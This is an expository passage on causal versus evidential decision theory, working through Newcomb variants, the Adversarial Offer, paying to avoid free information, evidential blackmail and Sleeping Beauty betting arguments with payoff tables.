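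Solomon adds that causal decision theorists who think this kind of risk aversion is irrational can reply that the preference for the envelope is irrational too, so CDT does not have to explain it. This reply is weaker against the Adversarial Offer, because Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that their buyer cares only about how much he makes on average, and buying loses him an average of $0.25.

### Newer causal theories

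Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that CDT is now a family of theories. They all recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they differ on problems where the better option depends on the forecast. In one example, a nearly perfect predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose Up or Down, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Forecast: Up | Forecast: Down |
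|---|---|---|
| Choose Up | 34 | 40 |
| Choose Down | 22 | 44 |

Arntzenius and Gustafsson compare the payoffs when the forecast is right, 34 and 44, and choose Down. Wedgwood, Gallow, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett compare the totals of the two rows, 74 and 66, and choose Up. Spencer and Fusco allow either choice. For Joyce, the right choice depends on how likely the agent thought each one was when she began deliberating. These philosophers also disagree about Newcomb Insurance when the predictor is nearly perfect and the agent knows that she will bet "right". Arntzenius and Gustafsson would have her take one box, because $125 is more than $25. But the payoffs total $50 whether she takes one box or both, so theories that compare totals allow either choice.

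Weatherson's comparison covers two options that are both ratifiable, so it doesn't settle what these theories recommend in the Adversarial Offer. Wedgwood's theory can be used to calculate an answer. It sets a benchmark for each possible forecast and measures how far each option's payoff is above or below that benchmark. It then averages these differences using probabilities conditional on the act, as EDT does. In Newcomb's problem, Wedgwood sets the benchmark halfway between the two payoffs for each forecast. Taking both boxes then always pays $500 more than the benchmark and taking one pays $500 less, so the theory recommends taking both.

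With more than two options, the answer can depend on the benchmark, and Wedgwood is unsure which one to use. The table applies three possible benchmarks to the Adversarial Offer, again dividing the seller's mistakes equally.

| Benchmark for each forecast | Buying a box | Declining | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best payoff available | −$2.25 | −$2.00 | Decline |
| Average payoff | −$0.71 | −$1.08 | Buy a box |
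| Worst payoff available | $0.63 | $0.25 | Buy a box |

A buyer who uses the average or the worst payoff therefore loses $0.25 on average on Tuesday. His choice on Monday gives him no evidence about the forecast, and in such cases Wedgwood's theory agrees with CDT, so he pays the $0.20. Wedgwood sees a different problem with the average, which is that counting absurd options can reverse the ranking of the sensible ones. For example, people could always give all their money to the politician they most despise.

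Adding terrible options does not change the best payoff available. A buyer who uses that benchmark declines the boxes, refuses to pay on Monday, and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But the seller can exploit him by putting $4 in each box instead of $3 when she forecasts no sale. Declining now falls short of the best payoff by $2.75 on average, while buying a box still falls short by $2.25, so he buys one. He loses 12.5 cents on average, and on Monday he would pay 10 cents to avoid the offer. An evidential decision theorist would still decline the boxes and lose nothing.

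## Why evidential decision theorists pay to avoid free information

An evidential decision theorist declines the boxes in the Adversarial Offer, so a seller who can predict her choices makes no money from her there. But in some other problems, she knows that tomorrow's evidence, whatever it turns out to be, will reverse her preference between two acts. She then loses money by paying to avoid that evidence, even though it is free.

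### A preference that is certain to reverse

Frank Arntzenius made this point in 2008, and a small version of Newcomb's problem is enough to show it. The opaque box holds $10 or nothing, the transparent box holds $1, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Before the agent looks inside the opaque box, the conditional expectations are:

- V(one box) = 0.9 × $10 = $9
- V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $11 + 0.9 × $1 = $2

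Once she has looked, her choice tells her nothing more about the contents, because she can see them.

| | Before looking | After seeing it empty | After seeing it full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $9 | $0 | $10 |
| Take both boxes | $2 | $1 | $11 |

She now prefers one box by $7, but she knows that after looking she will prefer both boxes by $1. Arntzenius thinks a rational agent should not be in this position. His requirement, Weak Desire Reflection, is roughly that an agent who expects to learn more, without forgetting anything or changing what she cares about, should not be certain that her preference between two acts will reverse. A similar rule applies to beliefs. Someone who is sure that tomorrow's evidence, whatever it is, will convince her that it is going to rain should already expect rain.

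EDT breaks the requirement because it uses probabilities conditional on the act. Let E range over the things she might learn. Her present probability for a circumstance K, given act A, is

P(K | A) = Σ P(E | A) · P(K | A, E),

while the average she expects for tomorrow's conditional probability is

Σ P(E) · P(K | A, E).

The first sum weights each possible piece of evidence E by its probability given that she does A, and the second weights it by its unconditional probability. The sums are equal if E is independent of her act, but the contents of the opaque box are not independent of it. If p is her present probability that the box is full, she expects that tomorrow she will, on average, value taking one box at 10p dollars and taking both at 10p + 1 dollars. Today she values them at $9 and $2.

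CDT uses P(K) in place of P(K | A), and the average of tomorrow's probabilities for K is always today's probability. The average of the causal expectations she might give an act tomorrow is therefore the one she gives it today. This holds only if the circumstances are specified finely enough that learning E cannot change the value of an act within a circumstance. If she treated "the box is full or empty" as a single circumstance, she would have to average over the two possibilities using probabilities conditional on her act, and would get $9 and $2 again. Lewis's dependency hypotheses avoid this by being complete, and Wells likewise requires each act and circumstance together to fix a single outcome.

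The buyer's regret in the Adversarial Offer does not violate the requirement, because although he is sure that he will think less of whichever box he buys, there is no particular pair of options for which he is sure his preference will reverse.

### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility should make any free and relevant observation before choosing. Ahmed and Salow set out the proof and its assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. An observation is free if the agent gives up nothing to make it, including time and other opportunities. The proof also assumes that looking does not affect anything that determines how well the available acts turn out.

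They illustrate the theorem with an even-odds bet of $1 on a horse. Suppose the agent thinks that the horse has a 50% chance, so the bet is worth nothing to her. A tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and she thinks that the horse has a 70% chance after the first forecast and a 30% chance after the second. If she listens, she bets only when the tipster forecasts a win, which gains her

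0.5 × (0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1) = $0.20

on average. If she thought the tipster knew nothing, she would ignore the tip and be no worse off.

In general, Good's theorem says that

Σ (over E) max (over A) Σ (over K) P(K and E) · u(A, K) ≥ max (over A) Σ (over K) P(K) · u(A, K).

On the left, she picks the best act for each thing she might learn, and on the right she picks a single act for all of them. The left side cannot be smaller, because she could pick that same act whatever she learned.

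The comparison in this proof holds under CDT but fails under EDT, because only EDT uses probabilities that depend on the act. An act may be the best response to each possible piece of evidence, even though being disposed to respond that way makes the bad evidence more likely.

### Looking inside the opaque box

Wells discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Looking is free, and she must pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor has forecast only whether she will take one box or both.

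A sophisticated evidential decision theorist foresees that if she looks in the box, she will take both boxes whether she sees a million dollars or nothing. Looking is therefore worth only $101,000 to her, the average payoff for two-boxers when the predictor is 90% accurate. If she doesn't look, she will take one box, which is worth $900,000. She will therefore pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed.

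Even after paying the fee, the evidential decision theorist ends up richer on average than a two-boxer. If the fee is $1, she averages $899,999, while a causal decision theorist, who looks and takes both boxes, averages $101,000. Her lead shrinks as the fee rises and disappears at $799,000, when she would stop paying anyway.

The agent who does best looks, sees what is in the box, and takes only that box, whatever it contains. She averages $900,000 and pays no fee. But she leaves behind $1,000 that she can see, and when the predictor has made a mistake, she takes an empty box. Neither theory recommends this. Wells thinks such agents are rich because the predictor rewards them in advance, and that the same is true of the evidential decision theorist who pays the fee.

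The problem shows that an evidential decision theorist will pay to avoid information, but a causal decision theorist can't cite her own winnings as proof that she handles it better. The problem also isn't a money pump in the usual sense, because the evidential decision theorist expects to leave with far more than if she had never played.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, consider a similar problem with a $1 fee and find it troublesome for EDT, though not the most damaging case. The agent's dollar buys her something, because it prevents her from later making a choice that she already thinks is a mistake. The buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's boxes can defend her payment in the same way.

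### When anyone might refuse to look

Ahmed and Salow argue that people can have good reason to refuse free information even when nobody is predicting them. Their example is an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. At a glance, the agent can place the hand only to within one position. If it points at 53, she learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54.

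She is offered two bets that each cost $0.60 and pay $1, one if the number is odd and the other if it is even. Before looking, she gives each a 50% chance of winning, so she buys neither. If the hand is at 53, her glance leaves two even numbers and one odd number possible, so she gives "even" a probability of 2/3, buys that bet, and loses. If the hand is at an even number, she likewise buys the bet on odd and loses. She can work out beforehand that looking is sure to cost her $0.60, so she would do better to pay $0.10 not to look, whether she followed CDT or EDT.

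The example depends on a disputed view of perception. If she could tell exactly which three numbers her glance had left open, she could infer that the hand was at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow reply that it is far from obvious that people always know exactly what their evidence is. Even if they are right, the clock example does not justify the evidential decision theorist's behavior in Newcomb's problem, because there she sees the contents of the box clearly and draws no false conclusion from them.

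Their replacement for Good's advice helps the evidential decision theorist more. They recommend making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking for the answer only when looking is a way to do that. If she looks in the opaque box, she takes both boxes whatever she finds. Looking doesn't make her choice depend on the contents, so on this view she has no reason to look. It is harder to say why she should pay to avoid looking.

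### Yankees against Red Sox

Arntzenius also looked for a problem in which evidential decision theorists end up poorer than causal ones. In his example, the Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game, the agent must make one of two bets.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

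Before she bets, a perfect predictor of both her choice and the game tells her whether she is going to win her bet.

Suppose the predictor tells her that she will win. Given that news, betting on the Yankees brings $1 and betting on the Red Sox brings $2. If the news is that she will lose, the Yankees bet costs $2 and the Red Sox bet costs $1. An evidential decision theorist therefore backs the Red Sox every time, and averages

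0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 per game.

The causal decision theorist assumes her bet cannot influence the result of the game. If she still gives the Yankees a 90% chance after hearing the news, she bets on them every time and averages 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. They support the first objection with Michael Dummett's work on when a person can coherently believe that she can affect the past.

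| | Told she will win | Told she will lose | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | +$1, in 90% of games | −$2, in 10% of games | +$0.70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | +$2, in 10% of games | −$1, in 90% of games | −$0.70 |

Among people who have heard the same news, those who back the Red Sox are always $1 better off. They do worse overall only because they hear bad news nine times as often. Wells accepts this reply to Arntzenius. The argument against EDT works only if the agent expects the Red Sox bet to do worse at the same time as EDT recommends it. But she expects it to do worse only before she hears the news, and EDT recommends it only afterwards.

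In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz objects to Ahmed's version of the reply, which counts a bad result against a theory only if the agent could have foreseen it from her evidence when she chose. Schwarz argues that judging theories by what the agent should then expect, given each act, already amounts to judging them by EDT. A two-boxer could equally well insist on grouping the players of Newcomb's problem by what is in the opaque box. Within each group, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers, who do better overall only because they face a full box more often. Schwarz admits he has no neutral argument for grouping players this way, and thinks Ahmed has none for grouping them by their evidence.

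The example has another weakness, which concerns the causal decision theorist's $0.70. Arntzenius assumes that she has no opinion about which bet she will make, and Wells shows what happens if she has one. Suppose she learns that she will lose. The Yankees will then win only if she bets on the Red Sox, so her probability that the Yankees will win must equal her probability that she will bet on the Red Sox. By the causal expectations, betting on the Yankees is better only if they have more than a 2/3 chance of winning, so she can favour them only while she thinks it less than 1/3 likely that she will bet on them. If she knows that she follows CDT, she can't settle on either team, much like the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo.

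Good news has the opposite effect. The Yankees will now win only if she backs them, so if she is confident enough that she will back a team, she has a reason to back it.

Adding a fee does not repair the argument. Suppose a bettor can pay a small sum before the series to silence the predictor. The evidential decision theorist pays, bets on the Yankees in every game, and makes $0.70 a game. The causal decision theorist also pays, because she foresees that bad news would leave her unable to settle on the Yankees.

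### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells therefore designed a problem in which CDT's advice does not depend on what the agent expects to do. A fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent has to take the box, but she can either take it for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying gets her nothing extra.

After the coin toss has determined what is in the box, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay for it, and then sets a light by the following rule.

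| | Forecast: she will buy | Forecast: she will take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | A coin toss decides | On |
| Invoice in the box | Off | A coin toss decides |

She may look at the light for free before deciding about the box. If she wants to decide without seeing it, she must pay $2,000. She knows all these rules.

Take a perfect predictor first. Suppose she sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor foresaw that, and the light could be on only if the box contained the check. If she takes it free, the check is twice as likely as the invoice. When the light is off, the position is reversed. Taking the box free then means that it certainly contains the invoice, while buying it leaves a 1/3 chance of the check. The conditional expectations are:

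| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the box for $3,000 | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

Buying is better by $333 whether the light is on or off, so an evidential decision theorist who looks will throw away $3,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, Wells values buying at about $2,900 and not buying at about $2,700 when the light is on, and at about −$3,700 and −$3,900 when it is off.

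Before she sees the light, her choice says nothing about the contents. A fair coin settled them without reference to any forecast, so the check has a 50% chance whether she buys the box or not. Taking it free is then worth $1,000 and buying it is worth −$2,000. She would much rather take it free, but she foresees that if she looks at the light she will buy. She has three plans to compare:

| | Check | Invoice | Average |
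|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee, then take the box free | $4,000 | −$6,000 | −$1,000 |
| Look at the light, then buy the box | $3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |
| Look at the light, then take the box free | $6,000 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

The evidential decision theorist does not expect to carry out the third plan, so she pays the $2,000 and loses $1,000 on average. The causal decision theorist looks at the light and takes the box for free, because that is worth $3,000 more to her than buying it, whatever probability she gives the check. She gains $1,000 on average.

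The first plan leaves her $2,000 worse off than the third, whether the box contains the check or the invoice. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, neither kind of agent is offered better boxes than the other. If we regard the box as something she already has, this is a money pump. She would certainly have been $2,000 richer if she had refused to pay the fee and refused to buy the box. Someone who collected the fee would not need to know what was in the box, or even what the light showed.

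The price of $3,000 requires a predictor with an accuracy above about 97%, but at a lower price a less accurate one is enough. If the price is below the figure in the right-hand column, an evidential decision theorist will buy the box after either light.

| Predictor's accuracy | She buys after either light if the price is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | $505 |
| 75% | $1,333 |
| 90% | $2,381 |
| 99% | $3,224 |

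She will then pay any fee smaller than the price to avoid seeing the light. For example, if the predictor is right 75% of the time and the price is $1,000, she would pay $900. As with the Adversarial Offer, the predictor only has to be somewhat more accurate than chance.

An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself to take the box free would have no reason to pay. Wells answers that causal decision theorists cannot bind themselves in this problem either, yet they do well. Under EDT, it would even be rational for her to become a causal decision theorist before the light comes on, if she could.

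### Do the two agents face the same problem?

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which evidential decision theorists have the same opportunities as causal ones but end up poorer. Ahmed distinguishes four decision problems that Wells's example could describe, and argues that evidential decision theorists do at least as well as causal ones in each, though they typically have better opportunities too. Ahmed also gives a separate case in which causal decision theorists have the same opportunities as evidential ones but do worse.

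The central complaint, as Weatherson summarises it, is that the two agents have different evidence when they decide whether to pay the fee. One knows she will later use EDT, and the other knows she will later use CDT. What each will do with the box affects whether the fee is worth paying, so their results are not directly comparable.

Letting an agent use one theory for the fee and expect to use another for the box shows how much there is to this.

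| Theory she uses for the fee | Theory she expects to use for the box | Does she pay? |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | EDT | Yes |
| CDT | EDT | Yes |
| EDT | CDT | No |
| CDT | CDT | No |

Two agents with the same expectations about the box make the same choice about the fee, so a causal decision theorist in the evidential decision theorist's place would pay it too. The payment costs the evidential decision theorist $2,000, but it is sensible given what she expects to do next. Oesterheld and Conitzer found the same pattern in their two-day pump.

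The fault must then lie in the later choice, and a defender of EDT can answer with the reply used for Yankees against Red Sox. Among people who see the same light, those who buy the box do $333 better on average. Buyers do worse overall because the light is on three times in four for people who take the box free, but only one time in four for people who buy it.

This defence is weaker than it was for the baseball bets. EDT recommended the losing bet only after the agent had heard news that made it look better, whereas here she pays the $2,000 before she has seen any light, when she can already foresee that looking and taking the box free would leave her $2,000 better off. Ahmed's own test, which is what an agent can foresee when she chooses, therefore seems to count against her. She can answer only that this plan is not available to her, because she would not carry it out. But the causal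 decision theorist who buys boxes on Tuesday could say the same about declining them.

Weatherson replies to Ahmed that the two agents also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem. The causal decision theorist thinks the opaque box in front of her is empty, and the evidential decision theorist thinks hers is full. If such a difference makes it unfair to compare their winnings, nobody can use the one-boxers' winnings to argue for EDT. This is a good answer to Ahmed, who does argue that way, but it doesn't answer someone who accepts EDT on other grounds and is happy to give up both comparisons.

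### A game without the difference in beliefs

Weatherson also offers a problem in which the agents have the same beliefs about their other choices. An agent sees how a fair coin lands, but a demon does not. She then announces "Up" or "Down", and the demon hears her and guesses how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted, almost perfectly, what she would announce after each result. She receives the following amounts, in units of value.

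| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she announces Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she announces Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she announces Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she announces Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should announce Up. After tails, she faces the choice between Up and Down that causal decision theorists disagree about. If the demon expects her to announce Up whichever way the coin lands, hearing Up gives it no information about the coin, so it guesses at random. Announcing Up is then worth 34, the average of 40 and 28. If the demon expects her to announce Down after tails, announcing Down reveals that the coin landed tails, and she receives 44. An evidential decision theorist prefers 44 to 34, so she announces Down. She receives 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

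Under Gallow's version of CDT, the causal decision theorist announces Up after tails. The demon then has to guess at random after heads too, and her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127. She does 10 worse than the evidential decision theorist after tails and 180 better after heads. When they saw tails, both agents knew that they would have announced Up after heads, so Weatherson concludes that Ahmed's complaint cannot apply.

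The result is only weak support for Gallow's theory, however, and Weatherson does not claim otherwise. When the coin has landed tails, the 400 does not affect what either theory recommends. If that prize were less than 60, neither recommendation would change, and the evidential decision theorist would have the higher average. With the prize at 400, versions of CDT that choose Down, such as Arntzenius's, have the same lower average as EDT.

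### When EDT stays consistent over time

Demski, whose contract exploited the gap between causal and conditional expectations, has also proposed a condition under which EDT's earlier and later advice agree. The payoffs must depend only on what the agent actually does, not on what she would have done if she had seen something else.

Demski's argument uses a tree of everything the agent might observe and do:

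1. An act at one point in the tree decides which branch she goes down, but leaves the payoffs on other branches as they were.
2. So the act contributes to her expectation at the start only through the cases in which she reaches that point.
3. That contribution is the act's conditional expectation at the later point, multiplied by the probability of getting there.
4. The act that ranks highest later therefore also ranks highest from the start.

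The original Newcomb's problem meets the condition. Before the predictor examines her, the evidential decision theorist wants to take one box, and she still wants to when the boxes are in front of her. A causal decision theorist would commit to one box beforehand but takes both if she hasn't committed. She can reply that her preferences are also consistent in a different sense, because she wouldn't want anyone to change her later choice while leaving the prediction the same. Demski finds this sense of consistency less useful because it ignores her willingness to commit.

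Demski's condition excludes the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, because the predictor has to forecast how the agent will respond to what she sees. It also excludes Weatherson's game, where the agent's payoff after heads depends on what she would have announced after tails.

Wells's problem is less clear. Once the coin has landed, the agent's final balance depends only on whether she pays the fee and whether she buys the box, not on what she would have done under the other light. So the condition, taken literally, holds, and EDT should be consistent. But she wants to take the box free before she sees the light and to buy it afterwards.

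The trouble is in the third step, which takes the probability of reaching a point in the tree to be the same whatever she does there. In Wells's problem it isn't. Suppose for a moment that the light were equally likely to be on or off however she responded to it, and keep the values from the table. Buying would average −$333 and taking the box free would average −$667, so buying would look better from the start as well as later. With the true probabilities, the comparison becomes:

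- V(always buy) = 1/4 × $3,000 + 3/4 × (−$3,667) = −$2,000
- V(always take it free) = 3/4 × $2,667 + 1/4 × (−$4,000) = $1,000

The condition must therefore also require that the probability of each observation not depend on how the agent would respond to it. Demski's argument then works, and the condition excludes both Wells's problem and Yankees against Red Sox. Demski may have intended this requirement. The predictor in Wells's problem has to forecast how the agent will react to a light that nobody has set yet, which means forecasting her policy. An agent who planned to buy if the light was on and take the box free if it was off could prove the predictor wrong. If the box held the check and the predictor forecast that she would take it free, the light would come on and she would buy.

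The condition does not excuse losses in the problems it excludes, but it does show where to look for them. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's two-day pump, the buyer learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday, so the condition holds even with the addition. EDT gives consistent advice there, and a causal decision theorist pays. In Wells's problem the condition fails, and the evidential decision theorist pays. To take money from her in this way, a trader needs a signal whose appearance depends on how she will respond to it, such as a coloured light wired to a predictor or a letter sent only to people who will react to it in a certain way.

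## Losses for evidential decision theorists from blackmail and from memory loss

A predictor can take money from an evidential decision theorist with a blackmail letter if he decides whether to send it by predicting how she would respond. She can also lose money without a predictor if a drug erases her memory, because her choice today is then strong evidence of what she chooses on another day in the same position.

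### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an AI system that trades shares and follows EDT. It has heard a rumour about the head of a company it has invested in, and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal. He also has the agent's source code, and can predict perfectly whether it would pay if he asked it for $100 million. He sends the request in exactly two cases:

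- there is no scandal, and the agent would pay;
- there is a scandal, and the agent would refuse.

The agent learns this rule from the message, but not which case holds. If it pays, it can be sure that there is no scandal, so V(pay) = −$100 million. If it refuses, it can be sure that there is one, so V(refuse) = −$150 million. Since V(pay) is higher, an agent that follows EDT pays.

The scandal has either happened or not before the researcher writes, and paying does not change that. The table compares an agent that would pay with one that would refuse.

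| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Gets the message, loses $100m | Gets no message, loses $150m | −$100.2m |
| Would refuse | Gets no message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150m | −$0.6m |

Both agents suffer a scandal 0.4% of the time, but the one that would pay hands over $100 million in the other 99.6% of cases. This is an expected loss rather than a sure one, because if there is a scandal, the researcher sends nothing and collects nothing. Still, being willing to pay never leaves the agent better off.

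Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use a version about a homeowner, called XOR Blackmail. She has heard that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor asks her for $1,000 in a letter that he sends only if exactly one of two things is true (hence "XOR", the logician's "exclusive or"): she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't. If 1% of houses have termites, homeowners who would pay lose an average of $10,990, and those who would refuse lose an average of $10,000. Yudkowsky, in the short entry *termite dilemma*, objects that this isn't blackmail in the usual sense, because the predictor didn't put the termites there and makes no threat.

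### How much a fallible researcher can ask for

*Functional Decision Theory* assumes a perfect predictor for simplicity and calls it a trivial exercise to substitute a fallible one. The algebra is easy, but it greatly reduces the sum that the researcher can demand. Let s be the chance of a scandal and R the chance that his forecast is right. Once the message has arrived, the chance of a scandal is

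- sR / (sR + (1 − s)(1 − R)) if the agent refuses;
- s(1 − R) / (s(1 − R) + (1 − s)R) if it pays.

Under EDT, the agent pays if the demand is less than the difference between these two figures multiplied by $150 million.

| Researcher's accuracy | Chance of a scandal if the agent refuses | Highest demand it will meet |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | $0.5m |
| 90% | 3.5% | $5.2m |
| 99% | 28.4% | $42.7m |
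| 99.8% | 66.7% | $100.1m |

Scandals are so rare that a message to an agent that refuses to pay usually means the researcher has made a mistake. He therefore has to be right about 99.8% of the time to get $100 million. A researcher who is right 90% of the time could still ask for $5 million and would collect about $4.5 million on average.

### Refusing to pay

If q is a causal decision theorist's probability of termites after reading the letter, then:

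- U(pay) = −$1,000 − q × $1,000,000
- U(refuse) = −q × $1,000,000

She refuses whatever q is. If she knows that she always refuses, she can infer from the letter that she has termites, but she still keeps her $1,000.

Agents who follow policy-based theories also refuse. One such theory is functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it appears, including in a predictor's forecast. On this view, her choice determines whether she receives the letter but not whether she has termites. *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts the payer's loss at $1,001,000 with termites and $1,000 without. The first figure should be $1,000,000, because a payer with termites never receives the letter and so never pays the $1,000. With this correction, refusing still saves an average of $990 if 1% of houses have termites.

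Causal and functional decision theory disagree about what would have happened if a homeowner with termites had paid. Under causal decision theory, she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, so a perfect predictor would have been wrong. Under functional decision theory, she would never have received the letter.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a more ordinary kind of blackmail, which works against CDT. A researcher has a computer virus that, once released, will crash the market and cost the agent at least $150 million unless the agent sends him $100 million within a day. He releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent would pay, so an agent that would predictably refuse never faces the demand. Once the virus is released, paying prevents the larger loss, so causal and evidential decision theorists both pay.

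### What an evidentialist can say

An evidentialist can point out that among homeowners who receive the termite letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Refusers do better overall only because they rarely receive it. Ahmed and Price defended EDT in the same way when Arntzenius's baseball bettor lost money. The defence is consistent. However, in Newcomb's problem one-boxers are richer on average both before and after the predictor fills the boxes, while in the termite case refusers do better on average before any letter is sent and payers do better among those who receive one. An evidentialist who argues from the wealth of one-boxers therefore has to explain why only the later average matters.

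The earlier average also matters to the agent. Suppose that the trading system learns of the researcher's plan before he writes, and that it can buy a filter that blocks his messages. With the filter, it expects to lose $0.6 million plus the price. Without the filter, it expects to pay the researcher when he writes, and so to lose $100.2 million. It will therefore pay up to $99.6 million for the filter, much as it would pay to avoid free information. Buying the filter is now a sure loss, because an agent that declined it and then refused to pay the researcher would have saved the filter's full price, whether or not there was a scandal.

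Another reply is the "tickle defence" of the philosopher Ellery Eells. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires may learn nothing more from her act, in which case EDT agrees with CDT. *Functional Decision Theory* answers that self-knowledge doesn't help here, because the letter and a refusal together prove that she has termites. This is right if the predictor is perfect. But if he can make mistakes, and she knows everything about herself that he used and how he used it, then she knows his forecast and can work out from the letter alone whether she has termites. Her choice gives her no further evidence about termites, so under EDT she refuses. The defence works only for agents with this unusual degree of self-knowledge.

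*Functional Decision Theory* also denies that a ratifiability test would save her, since EDT recommends paying even if she knows that she will pay. But this depends on the test, because paying fails the one that causal decision theorists use. If she is sure that she will pay, she is sure that she has no termites, so keeping the $1,000 has the higher causal expected value. However, an evidentialist who adopts this test is relying on causal expectations to make her choice.

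David Lewis complained that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed would reserve this complaint for a theory that told people to manipulate their own beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend taking the pill. That answers the charge of self-deception, but the homeowner has still paid $1,000 without changing anything about her house.

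### Sleeping Beauty

Most of the cases that involve memory loss build on the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga brought to philosophers' attention in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she cannot tell what day it is. The problem is how confident she should then be that the coin landed heads.

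"Halfers" answer 1/2. That was her credence on Sunday, and she always knew she would wake at least once, so she has learned nothing new by waking. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

A natural way to settle the dispute is to let Beauty bet. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) recounts a set of bets that Christopher Hitchcock devised in 2004, given here in dollars. On Sunday, a bookie sells Beauty a bet that costs $15 and pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her another that costs $10 and pays $20 if the coin landed heads.

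| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's bet | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet | None | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Anyone would consider Sunday's bet fair. A causal halfer also considers the waking bet fair, because she gives each result a probability of 1/2 and counts only the bet she is currently being offered. If the bookie adds a tiny bonus to each bet, she accepts them all and is certain to lose nearly $5.

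An evidential halfer avoids the loss, for a reason Arntzenius gave in 2002. If she accepts the bet today, she has strong evidence that she accepts it at every awakening. Tails would therefore cost her $20, and the bet is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $20 = −$5. So she won't bet at even odds, although she thinks heads and tails equally likely.

In 2010, Briggs gave a second set of bets, which makes a different kind of Beauty lose money. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang 2026) describes both sets. In Briggs's set, Sunday's bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and each waking bet loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. As with the first set, accepting every bet loses $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The table gives the value of the waking bet to each kind of Beauty, before any bonus.

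| | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, credence 1/2 | $0 (accepts) | −$7.50 |
| EDT, credence 1/2 | −$5 | −$5 |
| CDT, credence 1/3 | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| EDT, credence 1/3 | −$10 | $0 (accepts) |

So a credence is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. Let N(W) be the number of awakenings after coin result W, and X(W) what a single waking bet pays if the result is W. The two safe Beauties both accept a waking bet when

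Σ P(W) · N(W) · X(W) > 0,

where P(W) is Sunday's probability. The causal thirder includes N(W) in her credence, and the evidential halfer includes it in the payoff. The evidential thirder counts it twice, and the causal halfer leaves it out. Briggs proved that the two safe pairings are immune to all such bets, on the assumption that Beauty has the same information at every awakening.

Zhang uses these results to defend halfing, and argues that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty's situation, partly because CDT normally applies when the other relevant events lie in the past, whereas on Monday Beauty has yet to make Tuesday's choice. But CDT requires only that her choice on Monday not influence Tuesday's, and it doesn't, since she will have forgotten it. Zhang also says that a causal halfer who knew about Hitchcock's bets would refuse to take part in the experiment. She might, but she would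 be free to take part and decline the bets.

### Conitzer's book against evidential Beauties

EDT with a credence of 1/2, the pairing that Zhang favours, is safe only while all the awakenings are alike. In Conitzer's experiment, they differ in the colour of the room. The experimenters wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does not remember Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Each of the four sequences has a probability of 1/4.

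| Second coin | Monday's room | Tuesday's room |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | White | Grey |
| Opposite | White | Black |
| Opposite | Black | White |
| Grey | Black | Grey |

The bookie offers two kinds of bet:

- Before the experiment, he offers a bet that costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands "grey".
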